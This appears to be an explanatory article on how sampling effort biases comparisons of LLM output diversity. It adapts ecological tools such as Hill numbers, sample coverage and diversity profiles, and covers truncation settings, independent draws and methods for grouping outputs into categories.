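# Sampling-effort bias when comparing the diversity and dissimilarity of AI model outputs

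## Why measured diversity depends on the number of samples

Sampling-effort bias is an error in measured diversity caused by examining a limited number of samples. It affects research on large language models (LLMs) whenever researchers sample each model many times and compare how varied the outputs are. A larger sample usually contains more distinct outputs, and how fast the count grows depends on the model. Two models can therefore look similar or very different because of how much text the researchers collected. Ecologists have studied the same problem since the 1940s, because they find more species the longer they survey a forest, and LLM researchers have begun to adopt their solutions.

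### A model as a probability distribution

An LLM writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how evenly the probability is spread across tokens. Once the model, prompt and settings are fixed, every possible output has a fixed probability. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) writes this as p(s|x), the probability of output s given prompt x. The evaluator has only a list of independently generated outputs from which to infer properties of the whole distribution.

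A sample of a model's outputs can differ widely from the full distribution of what it can produce. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test in which models had to write about a famous physicist. They named about 6% of the people on the corresponding Wikipedia page, most often Einstein. The models may never produce some of the missing names, and may produce others once in a thousand attempts. A small sample is not enough to distinguish these cases, and further attempts could raise the 6% but not lower it.

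Safety and bias researchers measure variation in model outputs for several purposes. To detect hallucinations (confident false statements), an evaluator can ask a question repeatedly, group the answers by meaning and compute the entropy of the groups, a measure of how unpredictable the next answer is. High entropy suggests guessing, but McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, found that the usual ten answers give entropies that are too low. Refusals, ideally, would not vary at all. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, put 876 harmful requests to four small models under 20 combinations of temperature and random seed. Depending on the model, the verdict (refusal, partial answer or compliance) changed between runs for 18% to 28% of the requests. Bias researchers ask whether a model portrays some social groups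 more uniformly than others, and Dhingra (2026), in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, reviews evidence that model-written text about minority identities is more predictable. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) found that models' stories became substantially less diverse after the training that teaches them to follow instructions. Researchers also compare models with one another. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists tested the creativity of AI models*, describes a study by Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett in which different chatbots gave highly similar creative responses. Dhingra argues that whether variation is welcome depends on the task, but all of these measurements are made on a finite number of outputs.

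### Outputs as organisms, categories as species

The statistics carry over from ecology almost unchanged. An output corresponds to an individual organism, a class of equivalent outputs to a species, and a model answering a given prompt to the site being sampled. A species' share of the organisms at the site becomes the probability that an output falls in a given class. The mathematics does not require living things. Gotelli and Chao (2013), in *Measuring and Estimating Species Richness, Species Diversity, and Biotic Similarity*, define their methods for generic "elements" that each belong to one "type", and mention fossil genera and DNA sequences as other uses. McCabe and colleagues explicitly draw the parallel for LLM answers, citing the "unseen species" problem. *More Is Not More* (2026) uses beta-diversity, an ecological measure for comparing sites, to compare the opinions that different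 models express, and sampling effort distorts comparisons of this kind too.

A *category* is a class of outputs that the evaluator treats as the same answer or behaviour, so "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" count once. *Richness* is the number of categories a model can produce, not the number observed in a sample. *Sampling effort* is how much the evaluator draws from a model, measured by outputs per prompt, number of prompts, and tokens per output. Length matters when one output can hold several categories. For example, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, split each response into separate factual claims and group the claims by meaning, so a long-winded model supplies more claims per response than a terse one.

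An evaluator computes a *plug-in estimate* by treating observed frequencies as the true probabilities. If three out of ten answers are "Einstein", the formula uses 0.3 as the probability of that answer. Categories missing from the sample get a probability of zero, and since the probabilities must add up to one, the categories in the sample get probabilities that are too high on average. Gotelli and Chao warn that most plug-in measures of diversity are biased in small samples for this reason.

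*Sample coverage* is the total probability of the categories already seen, which is also the chance that the next output falls in one of them. The idea comes from Alan Turing and I. J. Good. In *Rarefaction and extrapolation with Hill numbers*, Chao, Gotelli and colleagues (2014) explain that coverage behaves very differently from a count of species because an endless number of very rare species can fit into a tiny percentage of coverage. *Mind the Unseen Mass* (2026) uses the term in the same sense for LLM answers, as one minus the probability of everything unobserved. McCabe and colleagues instead define it as the fraction of categories that the sample contains, which can be a very different number.

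### How many categories to expect in a sample

Suppose category i has probability pᵢ. One draw misses it with probability 1 − pᵢ. If the draws are independent, all n of them miss it with probability (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ, and so the category appears at least once with probability 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. Adding this up over all categories gives the expected number in the sample:

expected number of distinct categories = Σ (1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ)

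Adding each category's probability of appearing gives the expected number of categories in the sample. This works even though one category's appearance leaves fewer places for the others, because the expected value of a sum is always the sum of the expected values. Gotelli and Chao write this expected number as richness minus Σ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ, where the sum is the expected number of categories missing from the sample.

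Three invented models illustrate the formula. Narrow has 5 equally likely answers and Wide has 50. Tailed gives one answer half the time and spreads the other half over 100 rare answers with probability 0.005 each, so its richness is 101. After ten draws, the expected number of distinct answers is 5 × (1 − 0.8¹⁰), or 4.5, for Narrow and 50 × (1 − 0.98¹⁰), or 9.1, for Wide. For Tailed, the common answer contributes almost 1 and the rare ones contribute 100 × (1 − 0.995¹⁰), or 4.9, for a total of 5.9.

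| Draws | Narrow (richness 5) | Wide (richness 50) | Tailed (richness 101) | Wide ÷ Narrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.4 | 4.8 | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 9.1 | 5.9 | 2.0 |
| 20 | 4.9 | 16.6 | 10.5 | 3.4 |
| 50 | 5.0 | 31.8 | 23.2 | 6.4 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 43.4 | 40.4 | 8.7 |
| 200 | 5.0 | 49.1 | 64.3 | 9.8 |
| 500 | 5.0 | 50.0 | 92.8 | 10.0 |

Wide has ten times the richness of Narrow. Even with correct arithmetic, an evaluator would measure a ratio of 2 from ten outputs of each and 6.4 from fifty.

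The table also shows why the two meanings of coverage need to be distinguished. Ten draws from Tailed include about 6% of its categories, but the expected sample coverage is 52% because the one common answer is nearly always among the draws. For Wide, where all answers are equally likely, both figures are 18%. The eleventh output from Wide therefore has an 82% chance of being an answer not seen in the first ten, compared with 11% for Narrow.

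Measured diversity depends on the number of samples even when there are few possible categories. In the refusal tests, the categories are verdicts, and a request counts as having "flipped" when its responses contain more than one. If a model refuses a request 98% of the time and complies 2% of the time at a fixed temperature, five draws have about a 10% chance of containing both verdicts, and twenty draws have a 33% chance. A flip rate is therefore hard to interpret without the number of draws.

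All these calculations start from known probabilities and give the expected sample. An evaluator must instead estimate the probabilities from a sample, which Xu, Böttcher and Chou (2019), in *Diversity in Biology*, describe as a much harder problem. The problem arises even with ordinary distributions. McCabe and colleagues consider answers whose probabilities are proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on (Zipf's law). With only five possible answers, ten draws miss one of them on average.

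### The ceiling at n

Ten outputs, each sorted into one category, can contain at most ten categories, so counting categories in a sample this small can hide large differences between models with very varied output. Ten draws from a model with 500 equally likely categories contain 9.91 categories on average, and ten draws from a model with 5,000 contain 9.99. These averages differ by less than 1%, although the second model has ten times as many categories.

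Measures that take frequencies into account have the same upper limit. Many of them convert to an effective number of categories, which is the number of equally likely categories that would give the same value (ecologists call these Hill numbers). A plug-in effective number cannot exceed the number of categories in the sample, which cannot exceed n. For example, the plug-in entropy of ten outputs is at most ln 10, or 2.30, while the true entropy for Wide is ln 50, or 3.91.

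The mechanism is easiest to see in the Simpson index, the probability that two randomly chosen outputs fall in the same category. Call its true value S. Xu and colleagues derive the expected plug-in value after n draws with replacement:

S × (1 − 1/n) + 1/n

The extra 1/n arises because squaring the observed frequencies includes pairing each output with itself, and an output always matches itself. For Wide, S is 0.02, but ten draws give 0.118 on average, so the effective number (the reciprocal) falls from 50 to 8.5. For Narrow, the index rises from 0.2 to 0.28 and the effective number falls from 5 to 3.6. The plug-in ratio between the models is therefore 2.4, hardly better than the ratio of raw counts. With fifty draws it would be 5.5. Chao and colleagues note that the bias is less severe for measures that give rare categories less weight, but these don't measure richness, and with ten draws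 the error for Wide is still very large.

### Unequal samples and unequal spread

Sampling can spoil a comparison in two separate ways, and the usual precaution deals with only one of them.

The familiar problem is unequal sample sizes. If one team tests Wide with ten outputs and another tests it with fifty, they will find 9.1 and 31.8 categories on average. Anyone who compared these results without checking the sample sizes would think the second team had tested a model three and a half times as diverse. Dividing by the number of draws does not help, because it makes the smaller sample falsely appear more diverse. Narrow yields 0.45 categories per draw in a sample of ten and 0.10 in a sample of fifty. Gotelli and Chao say that this sort of rescaling leads to "serious distortions". Drawing the same number of outputs from each model removes the discrepancy.

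Equalizing the number of samples n does not remove the bias when models spread their outputs differently across categories. The observed count falls short of richness by Σ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ on average, which still depends on each model's category probabilities pᵢ. With ten draws from each model, the sample from Narrow omits an average of about half a category out of 5, and the sample from Wide omits about 41 out of 50. These shortfalls do not cancel when the evaluator takes the difference or ratio of the counts.

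Gotelli and Chao illustrate this with two woodlands that have 20 tree species each. In one, every species makes up 5% of the trees. In the other, one species makes up 81% and the rest 1% each. Two samples of 20 trees from the even woodland contain 15 and 13 species, and two from the uneven woodland contain 3 and 4. These counts are close to the 12.8 and 4.5 species expected from the formula above. Even an accurate count of 20 trees from each woodland would therefore make the uneven one appear to have about a third as many species as the other, although both have 20.

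Wright and colleagues make the same point about claims generated by language models. If n claims are sampled from a low-diversity model and n from a high-diversity model, that may be enough to characterize the first completely, while further sampling of the second would keep finding rare claims. Equal sample sizes therefore make the less diverse model look closer in diversity to the other than it is. Wright and colleagues adjust for this by comparing samples at equal coverage.

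Unequal spread can also reverse a ranking. Tailed has twice the richness of Wide, but at ten draws Wide leads 9.1 to 5.9, and it stays ahead until the 117th draw. Similar reversals occur in tests of problem-solving. The expression 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ is also the chance of at least one success in n attempts, which coding and mathematics benchmarks report as "pass@k" for k attempts. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) cites work in which models with extra training on checkable problems scored lower than their base models when allowed many attempts, and other work in which training on example answers raised success at one attempt but lowered it at many.

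Equal-n counts are still meaningful. Someone who will read exactly ten suggestions from a model may care only about how many different ones to expect, and for that person 9.1 against 4.5 is the right comparison. But a researcher would be wrong to present it as the ratio of how many different suggestions the models can produce.

### Where the parallel with ecology is better and worse

Language models are in some respects easier to sample than forests. Gotelli and Chao describe biodiversity sampling as usually labor-intensive, whereas Larsen collected 70,080 responses for a single paper. Cost is still a constraint when an evaluator needs many outputs for each of thousands of prompts, which is one reason hallucination researchers made a habit of generating ten per prompt. Another laboratory can also sample from the identical distribution later, as long as the model's weights and settings stay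 the same, whereas an ecologist cannot resample a forest as it was last summer.

The mathematical assumptions also fit model outputs more closely than ecological samples. The formula for expected categories assumes that each draw leaves the probabilities unchanged. Removing insects from a site meets this assumption only approximately, when the population is much larger than the catch, but generating an output removes nothing from the model. Organisms of one species also tend to cluster in space, so a collector who works in one corner of a wood will get a distorted sample. An evaluator can avoid the equivalent problem by requesting each output in a new conversation, since ten answers in a single reply or a continuing conversation are not ten independent draws.

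The analogy with biology is weakest in its categories. Biologists argue about species boundaries, but they share a taxonomy before they begin fieldwork, and none exists for model outputs. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) has to include a "context", meaning the determination of what is important in a setting, among its basic terms before it can discuss diversity. The speaker of the PyCon DE talk *Tracking Knowledge Diversity in LLM-Generated Responses* said, in answer to a question, that the fineness of the clusters affected the findings of the claims study. Xu and colleagues show that for biological traits that vary continuously, the counts likewise change with the width of the bins.

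A small sample can hide how much richness depends on this choice. Suppose a stricter evaluator splits each of Wide's 50 categories into ten equally likely variants. Richness rises from 50 to 500, but the expected number of distinct categories in ten draws rises only from 9.1 to 9.9. Someone who tried both classifications to check robustness would find a difference of 8% and might conclude that the choice matters little.

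The space of texts also has no natural limit, whereas a forest has a finite number of trees and therefore of species. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different texts of a thousand tokens, and the model gives each a probability above zero unless the sampling settings cut off improbable tokens. If the evaluator treats each exact wording as its own category, long outputs will almost never repeat, so the count will equal n at any practical sample size and sample coverage will stay near zero. Grouping texts into broader categories makes the number of categories manageable, though occasional odd or garbled outputs can keep adding new ones as long as sampling continues.

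## Choosing which kind of diversity to measure

Sampling bias is an error relative to some true value, so an evaluator has to decide which value to estimate before correcting the bias. Different measures of diversity can rank two models differently even when the evaluator knows the exact probability of every answer, so more data would not resolve the disagreement. Tailed, for example, can give 101 different answers and Narrow only 5, but two people who ask Tailed the question get the same answer 25% of the time, compared with 20% for Narrow. Tailed is more diverse if diversity means the number of possible answers, and Narrow is more diverse if it means how often two people get different answers.

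Ecologists argued about the same ambiguity for decades. Hurlbert's *The Nonconcept of Species Diversity* (1971) pointed out that two accepted indices could rank the same pair of communities in opposite orders. Hurlbert thought "which is more diverse?" was too loose a question, and wanted ecologists to stop using the word "diversity" and name the property they cared about. Newman and Peres-Neto, in *From metrics to meaning*, would keep the word, but argue that choosing an index is a value judgement about how much rare species should count, and that better mathematics cannot settle it.

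The same disagreements arise with language models. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) collected 9,000 metaphors on twelve topics from 15 models and converted each into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Metaphors about time were the least diverse when measured by how tightly each model's embeddings clustered. They were the most or second most diverse, depending on the statistic, when measured by the number of independent directions in which the embeddings spread. A researcher who picked the statistic after seeing these results could have reported time as either the least or the most diverse topic.

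### Hill numbers

For outputs sorted into categories, most of the standard indices turn out to be versions of one formula. Hill (1973), in *Diversity and Evenness*, related the number of species, Shannon's entropy and Simpson's index to a continuum of measures that differ only in how far they include or ignore the rarer species. The Hill number of order q is

D_q = (Σ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1 − q))

where the sum runs over all categories with a probability above zero. The result is an effective number of categories, as defined in the previous section. For Wide, every pᵢ is 1/50, so the sum is 50 × (1/50)^q, or 50^(1 − q), and the outer exponent turns this back into 50 whatever the value of q. Narrow gives 5 at every order by the same algebra. The order matters only when some categories are more likely than others.

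At order 0 every pᵢ^q equals 1, so the sum simply counts the categories and the Hill number is richness. At order 2 the sum is the Simpson index, the chance that two outputs agree, and the Hill number is its reciprocal. At order 1 the exponent would require dividing by zero, but the formula approaches a limit as q approaches 1:

D₁ = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

The Hill number of order 1 is the exponential of the Shannon entropy. Chao and colleagues describe orders 0, 1 and 2 as the diversity of all species, "typical" species and dominant species, respectively. As the order q grows without limit, the Hill number approaches 1 divided by the probability of the most common category.

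*Estimating Mean Rarity*, a guide to the ecology software package MeanRarity, treats a Hill number as an average of rarity, where a category's rarity is 1 divided by its probability. The order determines the type of average. Half of Tailed's outputs are the common answer, with rarity 2, and the other half are answers with rarity 200. The ordinary average of 2 and 200 is 101, which is the Hill number of order 0. Their geometric mean, √(2 × 200), is 20, the Hill number of order 1. Their harmonic mean (the reciprocal of the average of 1/2 and 1/200) is 3.96, the Hill number of order 2. Each output has the same weight in all three averages, but high rarities dominate the ordinary average and low rarities dominate the harmonic one.

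| Order q | Narrow | Wide | Tailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 50 | 101 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 50 | 60.5 |
| 1 | 5 | 50 | 20 |
| 2 | 5 | 50 | 3.96 |
| 3 | 5 | 50 | 2.83 |
| ∞ | 5 | 50 | 2 |

Tailed is therefore more diverse than Narrow at orders 0 and 1 but less diverse at order 2. It is more diverse than Wide at order 0 but much less diverse at orders 1 and 2.

### The replication principle

Researchers often report entropy without converting it to diversity. In *Entropy and diversity*, Jost compares this to using a sphere's radius in place of its volume. The radius is a good index of volume, but an engineer who put it into an equation that calls for volume would get dangerously wrong results.

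The replication principle tests whether a measure behaves like an amount of diversity. A measure passes if it doubles when the outputs of two equally diverse models with no category in common are pooled in equal shares. For example, pooling Wide with another model that has 50 equally likely answers of its own gives 100 equally likely answers. The Hill number rises from 50 to 100 at every order. Entropy rises only from 3.91 to 4.61, or 18%, and the Gini–Simpson index (the chance that two outputs differ) rises from 0.98 to 0.99. Jost uses the same numbers for two imaginary bird communities, one in Costa Rica and one in Indonesia.

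The risk of misreading the Gini–Simpson index is greatest when diversity falls. A drop from 0.99 to 0.98 after fine-tuning looks negligible, but it means the effective number of answers has halved.

The principle holds even when the two models' distributions have different shapes. Tailed and a model with 20 equally likely answers both have a Hill number of 20 at order 1, and if they share no answers, pooling them gives a Hill number of 40. Tom Leinster's book *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) proves the principle for Hill numbers of every order. Wright and colleagues chose order 1 for their study of factual claims partly because the principle lets them call one model twice as diverse as another. Equal-sized samples need not preserve such ratios, as the counts for Wide and Narrow showed.

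Not everyone accepts that the older indices need fixing. Ricotta and Feoli (2024) call the indices' non-linearity a "supposed" weakness. The Gini–Simpson index is 0.50, 0.90 and 0.99 for communities of 2, 10 and 100 equally common species, and Hurlbert suggested that for an animal meeting others at random, additional species really do make little difference after a certain point. The same can be true of model outputs. If a teacher wants to know how often two students will get the same essay idea from a chatbot, the relevant result is that the probability fell from 2% to 1%, and it would be misleading to say only that diversity had doubled.

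Leinster and Cobbold note in *Measuring diversity* that, at any given order, the entropy-type index and the Hill number always agree on which community is more diverse, so converting one to the other never changes a ranking. It makes sense to report a probability when the probability itself is of interest, and a Hill number when claiming that one model is more diverse than another by some percentage or multiple.

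### Which common measures belong to which order

Papers on language models seldom mention orders, and some barely mention a measure. *A survey of diversity quantification in natural language processing* (2025) found that most papers that measure diversity by the number of categories simply report that number. Readers can still usually work out the order and convert the published figure. The table uses Tailed's true probabilities as an example.

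| Reported measure | Order | Conversion of value x | Tailed, reported | Tailed, Hill number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of distinct answers or semantic clusters | 0 | none | 101 | 101 |
| Entropy, natural logarithm | 1 | eˣ | 3.00 | 20 |
| Entropy in bits | 1 | 2ˣ | 4.32 | 20 |
| Chance that two outputs agree (Simpson) | 2 | 1/x | 0.2525 | 3.96 |
| Chance that two outputs differ (Gini–Simpson) | 2 | 1/(1 − x) | 0.7475 | 3.96 |
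| Share of the most common answer | ∞ | 1/x | 0.5 | 2 |

Semantic entropy, the hallucination measure described earlier, is therefore a measure of order 1. Some recent work uses Hill numbers directly. For example, *Assessing the Geographic Diversity of AI's Platial Representations in Image Generation* (2026) applies them to AI-generated images. Other scores also account for how similar the categories are, and *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) gives these scores an order q as well.

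Average diversity over prompts depends on whether entropies are converted to Hill numbers before or after averaging. Suppose a model has an effective number of 1 on one prompt and 100 on another. Averaging the two Hill numbers gives 50.5, but averaging the entropies and then converting gives 10. Jost recommends averaging before converting when combining communities. Researchers should report which method they used, because the choice changes the result fivefold in this example.

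### Matching the order to the question

Newman and Peres-Neto are right that no order is correct for diversity in general, but an evaluator usually has a narrower question, which often determines which order to use.

Order 0, or richness, suits questions about rare behaviour. For example, a model that refuses a dangerous request 99.9% of the time and otherwise gives one of ten kinds of harmful reply, each with probability 0.01%, has a richness of 11, compared with 1 for a model that always refuses. The first model's Hill number is only 1.01 at order 1 and 1.002 at order 2, so at either order the two models look almost identical. But richness does not distinguish harmful categories from harmless ones, and a model with eleven differently worded refusals could also score 11. Richness is useful for finding out how many kinds of failure there are, but an evaluator who is worried about one specific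 behaviour should estimate its probability directly.

Order 1 suits questions about the range of answers that users typically encounter. Jost singles it out because it weights each category exactly by its frequency, while lower orders favour rare categories and higher orders favour common ones. Wright and colleagues wanted this balance when measuring the diversity of claims, and rejected richness because it does not reflect how often a model makes each claim.

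The Hill number of order 2 suits questions about collapse onto one answer, or about how often two users will receive the same answer. If only the most popular answer matters, its share is a simpler measure. The expected number of different answers in ten draws suits a user who will read exactly ten. Leinster and Cobbold show that it can be calculated from the Hill numbers of orders 2 to 10.

### What each order costs

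Low orders need the most data because they depend on the categories that a sample is most likely to miss. After 100 draws from Tailed, the plug-in estimate of richness averages 40.4, which is 60% too low. The plug-in estimate at order 2 is about 3.85, which is 3% below the true 3.96.

Even a very large sample may not be enough to estimate richness. Haegeman, Hamelin and colleagues (2013), in *Robust estimation of microbial diversity in theory and in practice*, took a soil sample of 26,079 bacteria from 2,880 species and constructed three hypothetical communities that could have produced it, with 10,000, 100,000 and one million species. The communities differed only in how many species shared the rarest 0.5% of the population, and the sample contained no information about that. In a simulation, a standard estimator also ranked two communities in the wrong order, giving one almost ten times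 as many species as the other when it really had one-twentieth as many.

The odd and garbled outputs of a language model could form such a tail, so a claim about total richness depends on assumptions about unseen outputs. Haegeman and colleagues instead recommend orders 1 and 2, which they could estimate robustly in the same simulated communities.

Another advantage of order 2 is that an evaluator can completely remove the bias of the plug-in Simpson index by not pairing each output with itself. Lande (1996), in *Statistics and partitioning of species diversity, and similarity among multiple communities*, explains that no such unbiased estimator exists for entropy, because its bias depends on the unknown number of categories. An unbiased estimate can still be imprecise. Ten outputs from Wide contain no matching pair 38% of the time, which makes the estimated chance of agreement zero and the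 estimated effective number infinite.

Rare categories hardly affect order-2 diversity, which makes it easy to estimate but useless for studying rare behaviour. An evaluator who wants to study rare outputs needs a large sample whichever measure they use. In the refusal example, it takes about 30,000 draws to have a 95% chance of seeing any particular kind of harmful reply at least once.

### Diversity profiles

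A diversity profile is a graph of the Hill number against its order, q. Chao and colleagues suggest plotting it from q = 0 to 3 or 4, since it changes little after that. The left end depends heavily on rare categories and the right end on dominant ones. A profile never rises, and it is flat when all categories are equally likely.

When one model's profile lies entirely above another's, as Wide's does above Narrow's, that model can be called more diverse without qualification. Tailed's profile starts above both, drops below Wide's at an order of about 0.6, and drops below Narrow's at about 1.7. Such crossings are common in nature. Leinster and Cobbold found that the profiles of 16 seabed sites off Norway crossed in at least 53 of the 120 pairs. They also compared surveys of a Caribbean coral reef in 1996 and 2005. The later survey found three fewer species, but at order 1 and above the reef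 had gained two to three effective species. Someone using a single order could have concluded that the reef had declined or that it had recovered, depending on the order chosen.

Profiles also distinguish distributions that have similar effective numbers at one order. Schaeffer and colleagues re-examined a claim that models' metaphors about time fall into two clusters, one about rivers and one about weavers. They pooled 750 responses from their 15 models and labelled what each compared time to. Among the 617 responses that committed to a single metaphor, the effective number at order 1 was 1.86. They point out that two categories of similar size can give this number, but so can one dominant category with a tail of small ones. Two equally common metaphors would give 2 at every order. Rivers made up 85.1% of these responses, so one category dominates and the profile falls towards 1/0.851, or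 1.18, as the order increases.

The remaining responses offered several metaphors each. Including them raises the total to 1,229 comparisons, of which rivers make up 49%, similar to the common answer's share in Tailed. The effective number at order 1 becomes 6.2, and the counts give 3.6 at order 2. At order 0 it is 37 if every different comparison counts separately, or 15 if the 23 rarest count as a single group, as they do in the calculation of the 6.2. This grouping leaves the order-2 figure at 3.6.

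A profile makes it harder to choose an order that favours a preferred conclusion. Roswell, Dushoff and Winfree stress that researchers cannot avoid deciding how sensitive their measure should be to rare and common species, and the MeanRarity guide warns that this decision can drive the result of a comparison. The safest practice is to state the main order and the reason for it before collecting outputs, then publish the whole profile. Chao and colleagues recommend reporting at least orders 0, 1 and 2. Readers can then check whether the conclusion holds if they give rare outputs more or less weight.

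Plotting a profile does not remove sampling bias. The true profiles of Wide and Tailed cross, but the average plug-in profiles from ten draws per model do not cross, and Wide appears more diverse at every order.

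## Sampling the outputs and sorting them into categories

An evaluator computes every Hill number from a table of how many outputs fell into each category. These counts depend on how the evaluator draws the outputs and which outputs count as the same. Statistical corrections for small samples cannot fix mistakes in either step.

### The sampling frame

The sampling frame fully specifies what the evaluator draws from. For a language model, it includes the exact model version, the prompts, the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message), the temperature, any truncation settings and the maximum response length. Changing any of these changes the probabilities pᵢ, and therefore both the true diversity and the estimate.

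Truncation settings have the largest effect on rare outputs. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens at each step. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, and min-p sampling keeps tokens whose probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's. The software then rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to one. The excluded tokens cannot be sampled at that step, however many outputs the evaluator draws.

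The table shows how many answers remain possible for the three invented models if each answer is a single token.

| Setting | Narrow | Wide | Tailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No truncation | 5 | 50 | 101 |
| Top-k, k = 20 | 5 | 20 | 20 |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 5 | 45 | 81 |
| Min-p, fraction 0.1 | 5 | 50 | 1 |

Tailed can have the highest or lowest richness of the three, depending on the filter. Unlike a filter, any temperature above zero leaves every answer possible. But a temperature of 0.5 in effect squares each probability before rescaling, which cuts Tailed's 100 rare answers from half of its outputs to 1%.

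Real models lose words this way at ordinary settings. Awad, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Sampling*, took 100 moderately rare English words and, for each, found ten passages from old books containing it. They checked whether various models could have produced the word at that point. At documented or recommended settings, between 22% and 57% of the words were unreachable in all ten passages, depending on the model. A model may still be able to express the same idea when a word is unreachable, since a synonym may survive the filter.

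Default settings also differ between models. Awad and colleagues list a top-k of 20, a top-p of 0.8 and a temperature of 0.7 for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and 64, 0.95 and 1.0 for Gemma-4-E4B. Comparing models at their default settings therefore partly compares their filters. Using identical settings helps, but the same filter can remove more words from one model than from another. One such filter made 22% of the words unreachable for the base version of Gemma-4-E4B and 57% for the instruction-tuned version.

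An evaluator who wants to know what users of two products will see should keep each product's own settings. To compare the models themselves, it is better to turn truncation off and set the temperature to 1, which leaves the models' probabilities unaltered. If a provider doesn't allow this, the next best choice is to use the same settings for both models and report them. Pooling outputs from several temperatures, which is possible with data like Larsen's refusal tests, measures a mixture that no user samples from.

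The same rule for response length should also apply to every model. A low token limit cuts off the wordier model's answers, sometimes before the part that determines the category. The evaluator should report the share of each model's outputs that hit the limit.

### What makes draws independent

Draws are independent when the result of one does not affect the others. Several ordinary software features can break this independence without warning.

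Some programs store responses and return the stored copy when they receive the same request again. Fifty identical requests may then yield one draw and 49 copies, and the model will appear to have no diversity. Prompt caching does not cause this problem, because it stores only the processing of the prompt and the model still writes a new response. A fixed random seed has much the same effect as a stored response, because the seed determines the random numbers that select each token. Exact duplicates among long responses at a temperature of 1 suggest stored responses or a reused seed.

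Outputs that share a conversation history usually look more diverse than independent draws. Five separate draws from Narrow contain 3.4 different answers on average, but when a model lists five answers in one response, the earlier answers are in its context and it can avoid repeating them. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of eliciting answers and found that asking for all of them in a single response gave the most diverse set. Memory features that carry information between conversations can also make outputs depend on earlier ones.

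Lists are worth measuring if users ask for them, but treating a list of 50 answers as 50 draws makes nearly every category a *singleton* (a category seen exactly once), which leads estimators to predict that many more categories remain unseen. Ecologists face this problem with traps that catch many insects at once. One of their solutions is to record which species each trap contains and use the number of traps as the sample size. An evaluator can likewise record which categories each list contains and use the number of lists as the sample size.

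### One prompt or many

Repeated draws on one prompt measure how much a model varies when the request stays the same. Single draws on many prompts mix that variation with variation between prompts. If a model had one fixed reply to each prompt, and each reply fell in a different category, 100 draws on one prompt would yield one category, while one draw on each of 100 prompts would yield 100.

Varying the prompt makes sense when the evaluator is studying a population of users who word their requests differently. The project described in the PyCon DE talk used about 200 topics and 200 variations of the writing prompt, so its results include the effect of rewording. To draw independently from such a mixture of wordings, the evaluator should pick one at random for every output. If the evaluator instead takes ten outputs from each of 20 wordings, outputs that share a wording will tend to resemble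 one another, and the 200 outputs will contain less information than 200 independent draws.

### Ways of sorting outputs

The simplest rule is exact match, which puts two outputs in the same category only if their text is identical, usually after ignoring capitals and punctuation. It works well for multiple-choice letters and for short answers from a known list. Liu and colleagues use it for requests such as naming a country in North America. Its errors typically split one answer into several categories, such as counting "USA" and "United States" as two answers.

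*Mutual entailment* groups outputs by meaning. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced the rule that two outputs belong together only if each entails the other. A classifier judges entailment, and a greedy algorithm uses its judgements to form categories. In the version set out in *Nonparametric Inference on Unlabeled Histograms* (2025), the first output starts a category. The algorithm compares each later output with one representative of every existing category, and starts a new category if none match. This avoids comparing all 4,950 pairs among 100 outputs, but it can still take many classifier calls, which was one reason McCabe and colleagues used only a fifth of one of their datasets.

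The result can depend on the order of the outputs, because a classifier's judgements are not always consistent. Suppose three answers say a bridge opened in "1992", "around 1993" and "1994". The classifier matches "around 1993" with each of the others but doesn't match "1992" with "1994". If "around 1993" comes first, the others both join it, giving one category. If either of the others comes first, there are two. Running the algorithm on several random orders shows how much the count depends on the order.

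Mutual entailment tends to split answers that differ in length. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, tested it on 1,000 pairs of correct answers, such as "It is Paris" and a full sentence naming Paris as the capital of France. The average similarity score was only 0.29, where 1 means full agreement. A model that switches between short and long replies will therefore appear more diverse than one with a consistent style, even if both always give the same answer.

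Another method is to convert each output to an embedding and group those whose similarity exceeds a threshold. Embeddings mostly reflect the topic, so this tends to merge answers that contradict each other. When Hoche and colleagues changed only the key fact in a correct answer, the average similarity between the two versions was 0.91. Raising the threshold separates more of these pairs but also splits paraphrases. Hoche and colleagues had more success with an encoder that reads the question along with the answer and is trained on pairs of correct answers and pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. With this encoder, the chance that a wrong answer received a higher uncertainty score than a right one averaged 0.76, compared with 0.68 for the best existing method. This is evidence that the encoder improves hallucination detection, but only indirect evidence that it makes category counts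 more accurate.

A language model can also act as judge, in which case the wording of its instructions defines the categories. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), the judge decides whether a second response would give the reader substantially new information, which is a looser standard than mutual entailment. Judges can separate outputs that belong together or group outputs that don't. In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026), Lee, Kim and colleagues asked a judge to group mathematical solutions by approach, and at first it separated solutions that differed only in notation or layout. They rewrote the instructions to list differences the judge should ignore and to have it merge doubtful cases.

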